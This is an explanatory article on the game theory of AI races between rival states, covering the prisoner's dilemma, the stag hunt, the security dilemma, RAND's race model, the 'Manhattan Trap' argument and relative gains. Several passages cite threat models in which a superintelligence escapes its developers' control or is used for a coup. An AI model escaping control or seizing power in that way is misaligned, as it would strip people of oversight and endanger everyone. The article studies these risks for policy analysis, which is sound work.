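# International AI cooperation between rival states: its game-theoretic limits

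## States, AI races and the basic games

International cooperation on AI safety means agreements between governments to limit how they and the companies under their laws develop the most capable artificial intelligence. Much of the recent literature concerns two kinds of system: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most or all of the mental work that matters to an economy or an army, and superintelligence, which would greatly exceed human ability in nearly all of that work. Scholars of international relations have studied for decades why it is difficult for rival states to agree on limits to warships, tariffs and nuclear missiles. One of their main tools is game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

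Governments find it easier to agree on the dangers of advanced AI than on limits to it. In November 2023 twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which expresses concern about catastrophic risks from the most advanced models but does not limit their development. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected that the chief executive of Alibaba had announced a road map to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, and that a pause by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, disputes this objection but explains the reasoning behind it, which is that both states might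 be better off if both stopped, yet each gains by continuing. On this reasoning, two governments can both refuse to bind themselves without malice, even if they understand the danger and would prefer a careful world.

### What a safety regime could require

The possible commitments range from light to demanding. A state that had to report serious AI incidents to other governments would suffer some embarrassment and might reveal something about its laboratories' work. Testing models before release takes time, and sharing the results reveals more than reporting incidents does. The American executive order of October 2023 required developers to give safety test results to their own government, which is much easier to accept than giving them to a rival government. By May 2024, eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes.

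Other measures would restrict development itself. A cap on the computing power used to train a model would slow only the most ambitious projects. A pause would stop the work altogether, for a fixed time or until some condition is met. An open letter in March 2023 asked for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Political scientists define the depth of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A pause is very deep by that measure, while incident reporting is shallow.

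No authority above states can compel them to accept or keep an AI agreement. Scholars call this lack of a world government anarchy, regardless of how much order exists. Oye (1985) observed in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that states cannot guarantee they will keep their promises, because they cannot hand ultimate control over their conduct to a higher sovereign. Jervis (1978) noted in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that a government cannot bind its successors either, since leaders and their aims change. States can still cooperate under anarchy, and Oye counts arms control, tariff truces and financial rescues among its results, alongside wars and panics. But an AI treaty would have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party must find it worthwhile to join and comply without being forced to.

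### Players, strategies and payoffs

A game consists of players, the strategies each can choose, and payoffs, which are numbers that rank how good each outcome is for a player. Here the players are two states. In the basic game, each state chooses once, without knowing the other's choice. It can restrain (develop AI under agreed safety limits) or race (develop it as fast as possible). A state gets T (the temptation) if it races while its rival restrains, R (the reward) if both restrain, P (the punishment) if both race, and S (the sucker's payoff) if it restrains while its rival races. In each cell below, State A's payoff comes first.

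| | State B restrains | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A restrains | R, R | S, T |
| State A races | T, S | P, P |

A dominant strategy gives a player its best result whatever the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good. If a game has several equilibria, the concept does not determine which one the players will reach.

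A state compares T with R if its rival restrains, and P with S if its rival races, and these two comparisons determine the equilibria. Mutual restraint is better for both states than mutual racing if R exceeds P. Assigning the numbers 4 (best) to 1 (worst) to the four payoffs in different orders produces five games. The last column excludes strategies that choose between racing and restraint at random.

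| Game | Order of payoffs | T | R | P | S | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Both race |
| Stag hunt | R > T ≥ P > S | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Both restrain, or both race |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | One races, the other restrains |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Both race |
| Harmony | R > S > T > P | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | Both restrain |

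### Five games and what diplomacy can do in each

In the prisoner's dilemma, police separate two suspects and invite each to inform on the other. Each does better by informing, whatever the other does, but if both inform, both get longer sentences than if both had stayed silent. In the table, a state that races gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival races. Racing is therefore the dominant choice, and both states get 2 when mutual restraint would have given them 3. A government is in this game if it believes that a lead in AI is worth more than the danger it adds by racing, that trailing a racing rival is worse than a dangerous race, and that both states would still do better under mutual restraint. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic scenarios for testing AI models, includes one in which a defence minister faces this choice over autonomous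 strike drones. A verifiable limit on both sides would keep rough military parity, but building while the rival holds back would bring a decisive advantage in the air. A promise alone achieves little in this game, because each state still gains by breaking it. Diplomacy has to change the payoffs, by penalising racing or rewarding restraint, or turn the single choice into a long series in which a state that breaks the agreement loses its rival's cooperation later.

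The stag hunt comes from Rousseau. Hunters who all keep their places around a stag will eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, he eats a little and the others go hungry. In an AI race with this structure, a state does best by holding back if its rival does and racing if its rival races. The game applies only if each government believes that even a race it wins is too dangerous to be worth starting, but that racing is better than standing by if the rival races anyway. Diplomacy can then consist mostly of assuring each state that the other will hold back, since a state that is confident of its rival's restraint has no reason to cheat.

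How confident a state must be that its rival will show restraint depends on the payoffs. Suppose the payoffs show how much a state values each outcome, not just how it ranks them, and let q be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint is the better choice if q(R − T) is greater than (1 − q)(P − S), so q must exceed (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)]. With the stag hunt numbers above, the threshold is one half. If falling behind would be a disaster, with S at −5 instead of 1, the threshold rises to seven eighths, although both states value mutual restraint as much as before. Jervis makes the same point with a hunter who will starve unless he eats today, and who is likely to go after the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. A hunter who voices his doubts also adds to the suspicion, because he gives the others a reason to expect him to leave.

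Researchers disagree about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) derives either game from one model, depending on the stakes, while *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that it is a stag hunt.

In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and the worst outcome for both is that neither does. An AI race would resemble this if a government believed that the world could survive one reckless developer but probably not two, so that it would rather concede the lead than race. Diplomacy can help the two sides avoid the worst outcome, but each also has a reason to use the talks to convince the other that it will never give way, and any settlement may well favor one side. Abraham and colleagues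 regard chicken as unrealistic for AGI. Their conclusion depends on their model's assumption that a single racer creates all of the shared danger, so a state that faces a racer cannot reduce the danger by holding back. They allow that a second racer might add to the danger. If it added enough, chicken would be possible.

In deadlock, both states prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. A government might prefer racing because it expects to win or thinks the danger is slight. Negotiators have no common gain to divide until such beliefs change, which may happen when governments consider the whole race instead of a single round. The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs per round of T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, which is a deadlock, but unsafe play builds up a risk that the player loses everything. Over the whole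 race, two players who always choose safely can expect 59 each, and two who never do can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Once the risk of disaster passes about 13 percent, the safe pair does better, even though the unsafe choice has the higher payoff in every round.

Deadlock gets less attention than it deserves. Wagner argued in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the problem scholars use them to explain. Oye took from him the rule of thumb that analysts who see conflict should suspect deadlock before asking why two states failed to realise a common interest.

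In Harmony, states need no bargain, but a government would have to believe that racing is so likely to end in ruin that it should hold back even if its rival races. Roussel and colleagues find Harmony in the part of their two-state model where the harm from losing control of a superintelligence outweighs the possible gains from winning. Diplomacy could at most spread the evidence for that belief. By Oye's rule of thumb, states that seem to cooperate may only be doing what each would have done alone, and a treaty that records this has no depth.

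The same two states can also face different games over different measures. *GT-HarmBench* matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship to chicken and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. Governments that cannot agree on a pause might therefore exchange incident reports easily, and doing so would be weak evidence that they could agree on a pause.

### The security dilemma

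The games take the payoffs as given. Jervis asked what makes the payoffs more or less favourable to cooperation. He began with the security dilemma, which is that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without endangering the neighbours. But before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and that navy could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade. The British objected to the German fleet as a threat to them, but often overlooked the threat their own fleet posed to Germany.

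Rival states can end up in an arms race that neither wants. One state arms for protection, and its rival sees a threat and arms in reply. The first government knows that its own purpose was peaceful and assumes that the rival knows it too, so it takes the reply as proof of hostility. Jervis thought this security dilemma was much stronger when statesmen do not understand it, because they see no drawback to building more arms except the expense.

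The severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one. The dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and the two postures look alike, because peaceful states then buy the same weapons as aggressors and have reason to strike first. Jervis thought Europe before 1914 resembled this case. If the postures look alike but defence has the advantage, the dilemma is milder, and Jervis thought this case described most of history. If attack has the advantage but the postures look different, aggression is still possible, though a peaceful state can buy purely defensive arms and gets warning of an attacker's preparations. States are safest when defence has the advantage and the postures look different.

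When states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, peaceful states can recognise one another, and a ban on offensive weapons becomes the obvious agreement. The distinction seems hard to draw for AI. A model that finds flaws in a country's own software so that engineers can repair them can also find flaws in a rival's. A data centre can train a medical system one month and a military one the next. Abraham and colleagues note that when capabilities look alike, uncertainty about them and about intentions pushes all sides to escalate.

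In terms of the table, Jervis found cooperation more likely when R and S are higher, when T and P are lower, and when each side expects the other to hold back. Lowering P helps only up to a point, because once mutual racing becomes the worst outcome, the game turns into chicken. He gave most weight to the fear of ending up with S by holding back while the other side races. That fear is why some American analysts around 1960 thought both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack. A state can improve its own prospects by making its rival less vulnerable, though it loses some power to coerce that rival.

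### What two-player models leave out

The table treats a state as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues, who make the same simplification, point out that policy results from many smaller contests within a country. An American governing party, for example, also wants to win a presidential election every four years, and what helps it win may harm the country's longer-term interests. A rival that looks inconsistent or insincere may just be internally divided.

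Companies build most AI systems. Abraham and colleagues assume that countries guide the choice between caution and speed, though they note that a fuller model would need other players, including private firms. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms instead. Each firm adjusts its speed from moment to moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and once the leading system gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate risk either can be an equilibrium, and at high risk permanent racing no longer is. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The results also matter for the two-state game because a government gives up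 little by signing a treaty if its companies would slow down anyway, but if they are racing, it must first be able to control them.

The basic games have only two players and two choices. According to Oye, cooperation gets harder as the number of players grows, and Roussel and colleagues expect additional states to shrink the range of conditions in which a moratorium is stable. They also suggest that a middle course, putting more effort into safety without a halt, might be rational in some narrow circumstances.

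The payoffs are beliefs, not measurements. Roussel and colleagues put the chance of catastrophe from racing at 15 percent, based on surveys of AI researchers, which they acknowledge are highly uncertain. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and list differing perceptions as a gap in their model. This gap is serious because if one government ranks the outcomes as in a stag hunt and the other as in a prisoner's dilemma, the second will race whatever the first does, and the first, if it knows this, will race too.

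Officials do reason in tables of this kind, though they sometimes leave out an outcome. In 1903 a British army memorandum, quoted by Jervis, considered railway building near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built, it would gain a defensive advantage. If Russia alone built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money without improving its position. The memorandum favoured building, without mentioning the possibility that neither side would build.

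## When an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is a problem of trust

Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on whether T or R is higher, that is, on whether a government would still race if it knew its rival was holding back. Writers on both sides of the debate mostly agree that a careful world would be better than a reckless one, but they disagree about how much a lead in AI is worth compared with the danger of racing for it, and about who would bear that danger.

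### A model that contains both games

Abraham and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, built a simple model that shows where a prisoner's dilemma turns into a problem of trust. Two countries each choose between restraint, which is a baseline pace of development, and racing, which is a faster pace that takes resources away from reducing risk. A country that chooses restraint still develops AI, but more slowly and carefully. Exactly one of the two will develop AGI. That country receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B, the value of adopting an AGI that someone else developed first.

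If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of arriving first. If only one races, the cautious country still arrives first with probability x, which is less than one half. Racing by either country imposes a cost c on both when AGI arrives. Abraham and colleagues have in mind the misuse of AI to make weapons of mass destruction, the loss of control over a system, and instability between great powers. The expected payoffs are:

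- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- R = 0.5A + 0.5B
- P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

A country that switches from restraint to racing raises its chance of arriving first by 0.5 − x, from one half to 1 − x if the rival restrains and from x to one half if the rival races. Arriving first instead of second is worth A − B, so racing improves the country's position by g = (0.5 − x)(A − B) whatever the rival does. The payoffs then simplify to T = R + g − c, P = R − c and S = R − g − c.

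If g is greater than c, T is higher than R and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is greater than g, R is the highest payoff and the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. In both cases P is higher than S by g, so a state whose rival races does best by racing too, however great the danger.

Suppose that arriving first is worth 10 and arriving second is worth 2. Two countries that make the same choice have an even chance of arriving first, but a cautious country has only a 30 percent chance against a racing one. Racing then improves a country's odds by 20 percentage points, so its expected gain from racing, g, is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust depends on how large the shared harm from racing is compared with this gain.

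| | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| T | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| R | 6 | 6 |
| P | 5 | 3 |
| S | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

Governments could also change the game without changing the danger. If the winner agreed to share the technology, raising B from 2 to 6, g would fall to 0.8 and the game would be a stag hunt even with a cost of 1. A change in the technology could have the opposite effect. If a cautious country had only a 5 percent chance against a racing one, g would be 3.6, and a cost of 3 would no longer be enough to prevent a prisoner's dilemma.

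Some models produce a prisoner's dilemma because they leave the danger of AI out of governments' payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives each economy a security payoff that rises with its own AI capability and falls with its rival's. It leaves out the risk of misaligned AI because it treats defeat by a rival as an immediate risk and misalignment as a future one. Safety work then only slows a country down, so each does as little as possible. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the highest growth. Adding repeated play, pre-emptive strikes or weapons that upset the military balance makes the rivalry worse. Adding existential risks that accumulate can create conditions for cooperation. In both papers, the result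 depends on whether a government counts the danger as its own loss.

### How much confidence restraint requires

In Abraham and colleagues' model, a country that races gains g whatever its rival does, but loses c only if the rival restrains, because a racing rival has already created the danger. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if the probability that the rival restrains exceeds g/c. Abraham and colleagues do not calculate this threshold, but it follows from putting their payoffs into the general formula for a stag hunt, (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)], where P − S is g and R − T is c − g.

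| Shared cost c (with g = 1.6) | Game | Confidence needed to restrain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
| 1.7 | Stag hunt | 94% |
| 2 | Stag hunt | 80% |
| 3 | Stag hunt | 53% |
| 8 | Stag hunt | 20% |

Two countries may therefore still race even when they are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. Just past the dividing line, both prefer mutual restraint, but they will race unless each is almost certain that the other will hold back. A government that thinks its rival is as likely to race as not will hold back only if the danger is more than twice g. With a cost of 3, the danger is slightly less than twice g, so such a government would race.

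Doubts about what the other side believes can have the same effect. Suppose both governments put the cost at 3, but each thinks there is an even chance that the other puts it at 1 and will race regardless. Neither can then be more than 50 percent confident that the other will hold back, and each needs 53 percent confidence to hold back itself. Both race, although both see the danger and would keep an agreement if each knew that the other saw it too. Abraham and colleagues therefore think restraint requires common knowledge of the risks and a way to verify what the other side is doing. They also model countries choosing repeatedly until AGI arrives, in which case the profits from ordinary AI along the way matter too.

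### Danger as a probability

A forum post of August 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, treats the danger as a probability of catastrophe. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. If one side builds it, that side loses control with probability p, causing a catastrophe that gives both sides D, a large negative number. Otherwise the builder gets W and the other side gets −W. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the risk is still p.

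A state that builds while its rival pauses can expect (1 − p)W − p|D|, where |D| is how bad the catastrophe would be. If it pauses too, it gets 0. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when p exceeds W / (W + |D|). That threshold is 50 percent if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is ninety-nine times as bad. According to the post, the factor of nine is conservative, since catastrophe would mean a complete loss of human control over the future and probably extinction.

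The harm from losing the race does not appear in the formula, because neither T nor R includes a defeat. Fear of defeat therefore cannot turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, as the post points out. But a worse defeat lowers S, and in any stag hunt a lower S means a state must be more confident that its rival will show restraint before it does the same. With a 20 percent risk of a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good, the game is clearly a stag hunt. If losing is only as bad as winning is good, a state needs to be 44 percent confident that its rival will show restraint. If losing is as bad as the catastrophe, it needs to be 80 percent confident.

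The dispute arises partly because writers are modeling different choices. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), also call competition between the United States and China a stag hunt. One shared gain they hope for is preventing mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other. The stag hunt model is more plausible here than for superintelligence, because a government gives up little or none of its lead by helping to prevent a misunderstanding.

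### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to AGI, if true, make the race too dangerous to start.

The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage. For that to happen, the gain in capability would have to be sudden, since rivals could otherwise keep pace or intervene, and the system would have to stop a nuclear power from retaliating. The case also assumes that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. A government that did not understand what superintelligence could do would have no motive to race for it.

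Katzke and Futerman argue that a race between such states could lead to war. If a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, that power would see a rival's project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. They consider three ways the United States could avoid this, and find a problem with each. If its rivals didn't understand the stakes, there would be nobody to race against. A secret project of that size would be hard to hide, and the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. China might hold off if it expected to win, but only in a race so close that the United States would have no lead to give up for safety. Espionage makes matters worse for the leader, because the rival keeps up if it succeeds and has more reason to attack if it fails.

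The next danger is losing control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that this is both more likely and more harmful if the assumption of a decisive advantage holds, though they do not estimate how likely it is. A system able to overwhelm the armies of great powers could also destroy its developer if it escaped control. A sudden gain in capability would leave little time to develop new methods of control, and competition would draw researchers away from that work.

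Even if a state kept control of its AI system, the few people in command of it would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens that the state had over other countries, which would make a coup much easier. An American project meant to protect liberal democracy from Chinese power could therefore end liberal democracy in the United States.

Katzke and Futerman conclude from these dangers that each state would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would build it only if it expected the other to. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. They add that verification can be far from perfect, because the more a state prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing, the less confident it needs to be that the other will hold back.

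That last step follows only if the danger of mutual racing grows proportionally more than the value of arriving first. In the RAND model, the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing is c, and the required confidence is g/c. A decisive military advantage would raise c, as Katzke and Futerman argue, but it would also raise g, because it makes arriving first more valuable. If both doubled, the required confidence would not change.

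Their illustrations lead to very different thresholds. Their payoff table gives each side 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one side cooperates, the printed table gives it 2 and the defector 0, which would make cooperation the best choice whatever the rival did. The trust dilemma described in their text requires swapping those two numbers. With that correction, a state needs only 11 percent confidence that its rival will cooperate for cooperation to be worthwhile.

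Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which racing is rational. The United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it does not build, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will, and it regards every result of that as being as disastrous as losing control. Holding back would be safer only if the United States were more than 90 percent confident that China would not build. If the danger of war and of a coup raised the total risk of racing to 30 percent, that threshold would fall to 70 percent. Their argument depends on these additional dangers being large, but they argue for them from the logic of the situation and do not measure them.

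They also suggest that two governments might trust each other simply because each knows the other is rational. But a stag hunt has two equilibria, and perfectly rational governments can end up in either.

### Who bears the danger

The problem of trust arises only because the danger is shared, which gives a careful state a reason to race if its rival does. Suppose instead that a racing state endangered only itself, as in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. In the RAND model, S would then be R − g, because a rival's recklessness would no longer harm a cautious state. With g at 1.6 and a private loss of 3, T would be 4.6, R would be 6, P would be 3 and S would be 4.4. Restraint would be the better choice whatever the rival did, so neither state would need to trust the other. With a private loss of 1, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma.

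Only some of the dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe are shared in this way. An uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten everyone, and a war would harm both sides. But the concentration of power within a country would mainly harm the country that builds the system, so that country has a reason to hold back even if its rival does not. This affects the decision only if leaders see it as a loss. Leaders who expected to control the system might welcome the power, and the warning about liberal democracy gives the Chinese government little reason to stop.

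A government might also expect to shift some of the danger onto others. Abraham and colleagues note that one country may be better able than another to do this, which would give the two different payoffs. A country that expected to bear only a third of a loss of 3 would again have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, even if its rival did not.

### Whether caution costs speed

In the RAND model, racing benefits a country only because it improves the country's chance of arriving first. If x were one half, g would be zero and nobody would have a reason to race. Abraham and colleagues mention that haste might stall development if minor accidents provoked a public backlash. Roussel and colleagues assume the more common view, that testing a system's abilities and deploying it in stages reduce risk but slow progress.

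Faster safety research would reduce that tax, though it might not end the race. Fudenberg and Koh find that with faster safety progress, racing is an equilibrium under fewer conditions and joint restraint under more. Yet in a version of their model where the risk of disaster rises in proportion to how far capability is ahead of safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as developers can advance capability. Their model concerns firms, but it suggests that governments should not rely on research alone, because states may still race even when joint restraint would be stable.

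### Whether only the winner's system matters

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one, so only the winner's system matters and a second racer adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues make a similar simplification by setting the cost at c whether one country races or both do. As a result, racing is the best reply to racing in both models unless catastrophe is certain.

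A second racer could add to the danger, for example if the loser's system could also escape control. If c is 3 and this added danger lowers P from 3 to 2, while S stays at 1.4, a state needs only 30 percent confidence in its rival, down from 53 percent. If it lowers P to 1, holding back is better even against a racing rival. A model in a reply to the forum post has a similar result. If a loser's misaligned system can also cause catastrophe, mutual restraint becomes the only equilibrium once the probability of catastrophe is high enough.

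Roussel and colleagues reach a similar result with a model in which the risk depends on how careful the winner was, so a state that pauses and happens to win anyway prevents the catastrophe. If racing carries their 15 percent risk, the two states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing and there is little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas make mutual restraint an equilibrium once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Once it is about 8.9 times as bad, a state does better to pause even if its rival races. If the loser of a safe race gets 30 percent of the winner's payoff, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

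The RAND model has no equivalent of the second figure, because one country racing is enough to inflict the full harm on everyone, even if the cautious country wins. The theory therefore cannot settle whether a government should hold back alone. The answer depends on the technical question of how far one careful developer can reduce the danger that a reckless one creates.

### What leaders believe

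These costs and probabilities matter only as far as leaders believe in them. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They point to more than 30,000 signatures on the 2023 letter calling for a pause, a statement the same year that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and a poll in which 61 percent of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity. They also cite the safety institutes and the executive order of that period as evidence that governments had taken up the concern.

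This evidence shows that people are worried, but it doesn't show what a government would give up for safety. A government gives up much less by testing models and founding institutes than by abandoning a lead. Abraham and colleagues cite the White House's AI action plan of July 2025, which stressed national leadership, as an example of the competitive pressure on governments.

Company leaders have been more explicit about the risk. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the probability of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is not zero. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Amodei called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. But these men do not decide for states, and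 the forum post's evidence about China's leadership is a speech in which Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control. The post leaves the speech's significance uncertain.

Believing that the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent would not be enough by itself to make a state hold back either. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, 10 percent is the dividing line between a prisoner's dilemma and a problem of trust in the forum model, and a state would hold back only if it were certain that its rival would too. If the risk were 15 percent and defeat were as bad as winning is good, the state would need to be 63 percent confident that its rival would hold back.

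### The case that racing is the best choice

The forum post quotes two writers who believe that states will race whatever the danger. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that if governments took AI seriously enough to fear it, they would also see that a delay of a few months could leave them permanently behind. In the RAND model's terms, the beliefs that raise c also raise g, so convincing leaders of the danger may do little to discourage racing. Aschenbrenner also thought that breakout, a sudden return to racing, would be too easy and too tempting for any arms control agreement to last.

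Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that AI lacks the feature that made nuclear deterrence work. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them and keep them to answer an attack. Those who fear superintelligence think that building it and using it are the same act. If they are right, a state that has held back has nothing to retaliate with, and the race is over once its rival secretly builds a system that works. Ash concluded that deterrence could work only if the probability of catastrophe was well above 50 percent.

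The forum post replies that, by its formula, a threshold of 50 percent applies only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. This is correct for a state that knows its rival is holding back, but Ash describes a state that does not know this and regards defeat as ruin. Suppose that defeat and catastrophe are each nine times as bad as winning is good. A state that is certain of its rival's restraint should hold back once the probability of catastrophe passes 10 percent. That threshold rises to 15 percent if the state is 90 percent confident that its rival will hold back, 40 percent if it is 50 percent confident, and 64 percent if it is 25 percent confident.

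Ash's figure is therefore reasonable for a government that dreads defeat and has little confidence in its rival. His argument does not make racing a dominant strategy, since the same government would hold back if it could be sure that its rival was doing so. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, concludes that states in a winner-takes-all race cannot rely on trust and must restructure the game. On the numbers above, good evidence of the rival's restraint could lower the threshold from 64 percent to 15 percent without changing what either side wants. That evidence would have to come from verification. If Aschenbrenner is right about breakout, it would have to show both that the rival is holding back today and that it could not resume the race before anyone could respond.

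## Relative gains and unequal rivals

A government may reject an agreement because it thinks its rival gains more from it, even with good evidence that the rival is holding back. Scholars distinguish a state's absolute gain, which is how much better off a deal makes it, from its relative gain, which is how much it gains compared with its rival. If a deal is worth 3 to one state and 2 to the other, both make an absolute gain, but the second gains 1 less than the first. The payoffs in the earlier examples included only each state's own gains and losses, and the two states were mostly treated as equals. Real rivals in AI may be unequal and may care a good deal about who is ahead.

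### Why a state might refuse a profitable deal

Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) criticised scholars who accepted that anarchy makes cooperation difficult but expected international institutions to solve the problem. Grieco was a realist, a member of the school that sees states as competing for security under anarchy. He thought each state's main aim in any relationship is to stop others from improving their position at its expense. A state will therefore stay out of an arrangement, leave it or limit its commitment if its partners gain more, even if its own gains are large.

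Grieco also expressed the idea as a formula, in which a state values a deal at its own gain minus k times the amount by which its partner's gain exceeds its own. Here k measures how sensitive the state is to gaps. Lieshout (1992) showed in *Neo-institutional realism* that the formula allows some deals that Grieco's verbal claim rules out. Suppose a state gains 25 from a deal and its partner gains 60. Under the verbal claim, the state refuses because its partner gains 35 more. With k at 0.7, the formula values the deal at 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state accepts. Lieshout considered this a defect, but it makes the theory more plausible because whether a state refuses depends on how much it minds the gap.

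Lieshout also objected that Grieco ignored what would happen without the deal. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally benefits far more. A danger from AI that threatened both rivals could have the same effect, so gains have to be measured against the outcome without an agreement.

Dividing Grieco's formula by 1 + k simplifies it without changing the resulting decisions. A state then values a deal at its own gain minus ψ (psi) times its rival's gain, where ψ equals k/(1 + k). As ψ rises from 0 to 1, the state goes from caring only about its own gain to caring only about the gap between the two gains. In Lieshout's example, k is 0.7, so ψ is about 0.41. The table applies the simplified formula to the deal worth 3 and 2, assuming that both states have the same ψ.

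| ψ | Value to the state that gains 3 | Value to the state that gains 2 | Does the second state accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 | Indifferent |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | −0.4 | No |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | No |

The state that gains 2 refuses once ψ exceeds two thirds, the smaller gain divided by the larger. A more equal division can save the deal if ψ is below 1. With ψ at 0.8, dividing the same total into 2.7 and 2.3 leaves the state with the smaller share a value of 0.14. At ψ = 1, no division can give both states a positive value, because any lead one state gains is an equal loss to the other. The best they can do is split the gains equally, which leaves both indifferent.

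### When a rival's gain matters

Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states, but the effect weakens as the number of competitors grows. Suppose a third rival stays outside the deal and gains nothing, and each state compares its own gain with the average gain of its rivals. For the state that gains 2, that average is now 1.5. Even with ψ at 1, it values the deal at 0.5 and accepts, because it gains more on the outsider than it loses to its partner.

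Relative gains matter less when many states compete, as they do in trade, but advanced AI has few leading competitors. Roussel and colleagues model only two states because so much of the world's computing infrastructure and talent is concentrated in a few places. Other countries would reduce the two leaders' concern about relative gains only if the leaders regarded them as serious competitors. Snidal allowed that relative gains could still shape cooperation when a few states dominate.

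Robert Powell, also in 1991, explained the concern by a state's circumstances rather than its preferences. A state that cares only about its own welfare still has reason to worry about a rival's gain if the rival could later use that gain against it. Suppose the deal worth 3 and 2 gives the larger gainer a 10 percent chance of later inflicting a loss of 30 on the other. The smaller gainer's expected loss is 3, more than its gain of 2, so it refuses. If the chance is 5 percent, the expected loss is 1.5 and it accepts. It behaves as if ψ were 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, although its preferences have not changed.

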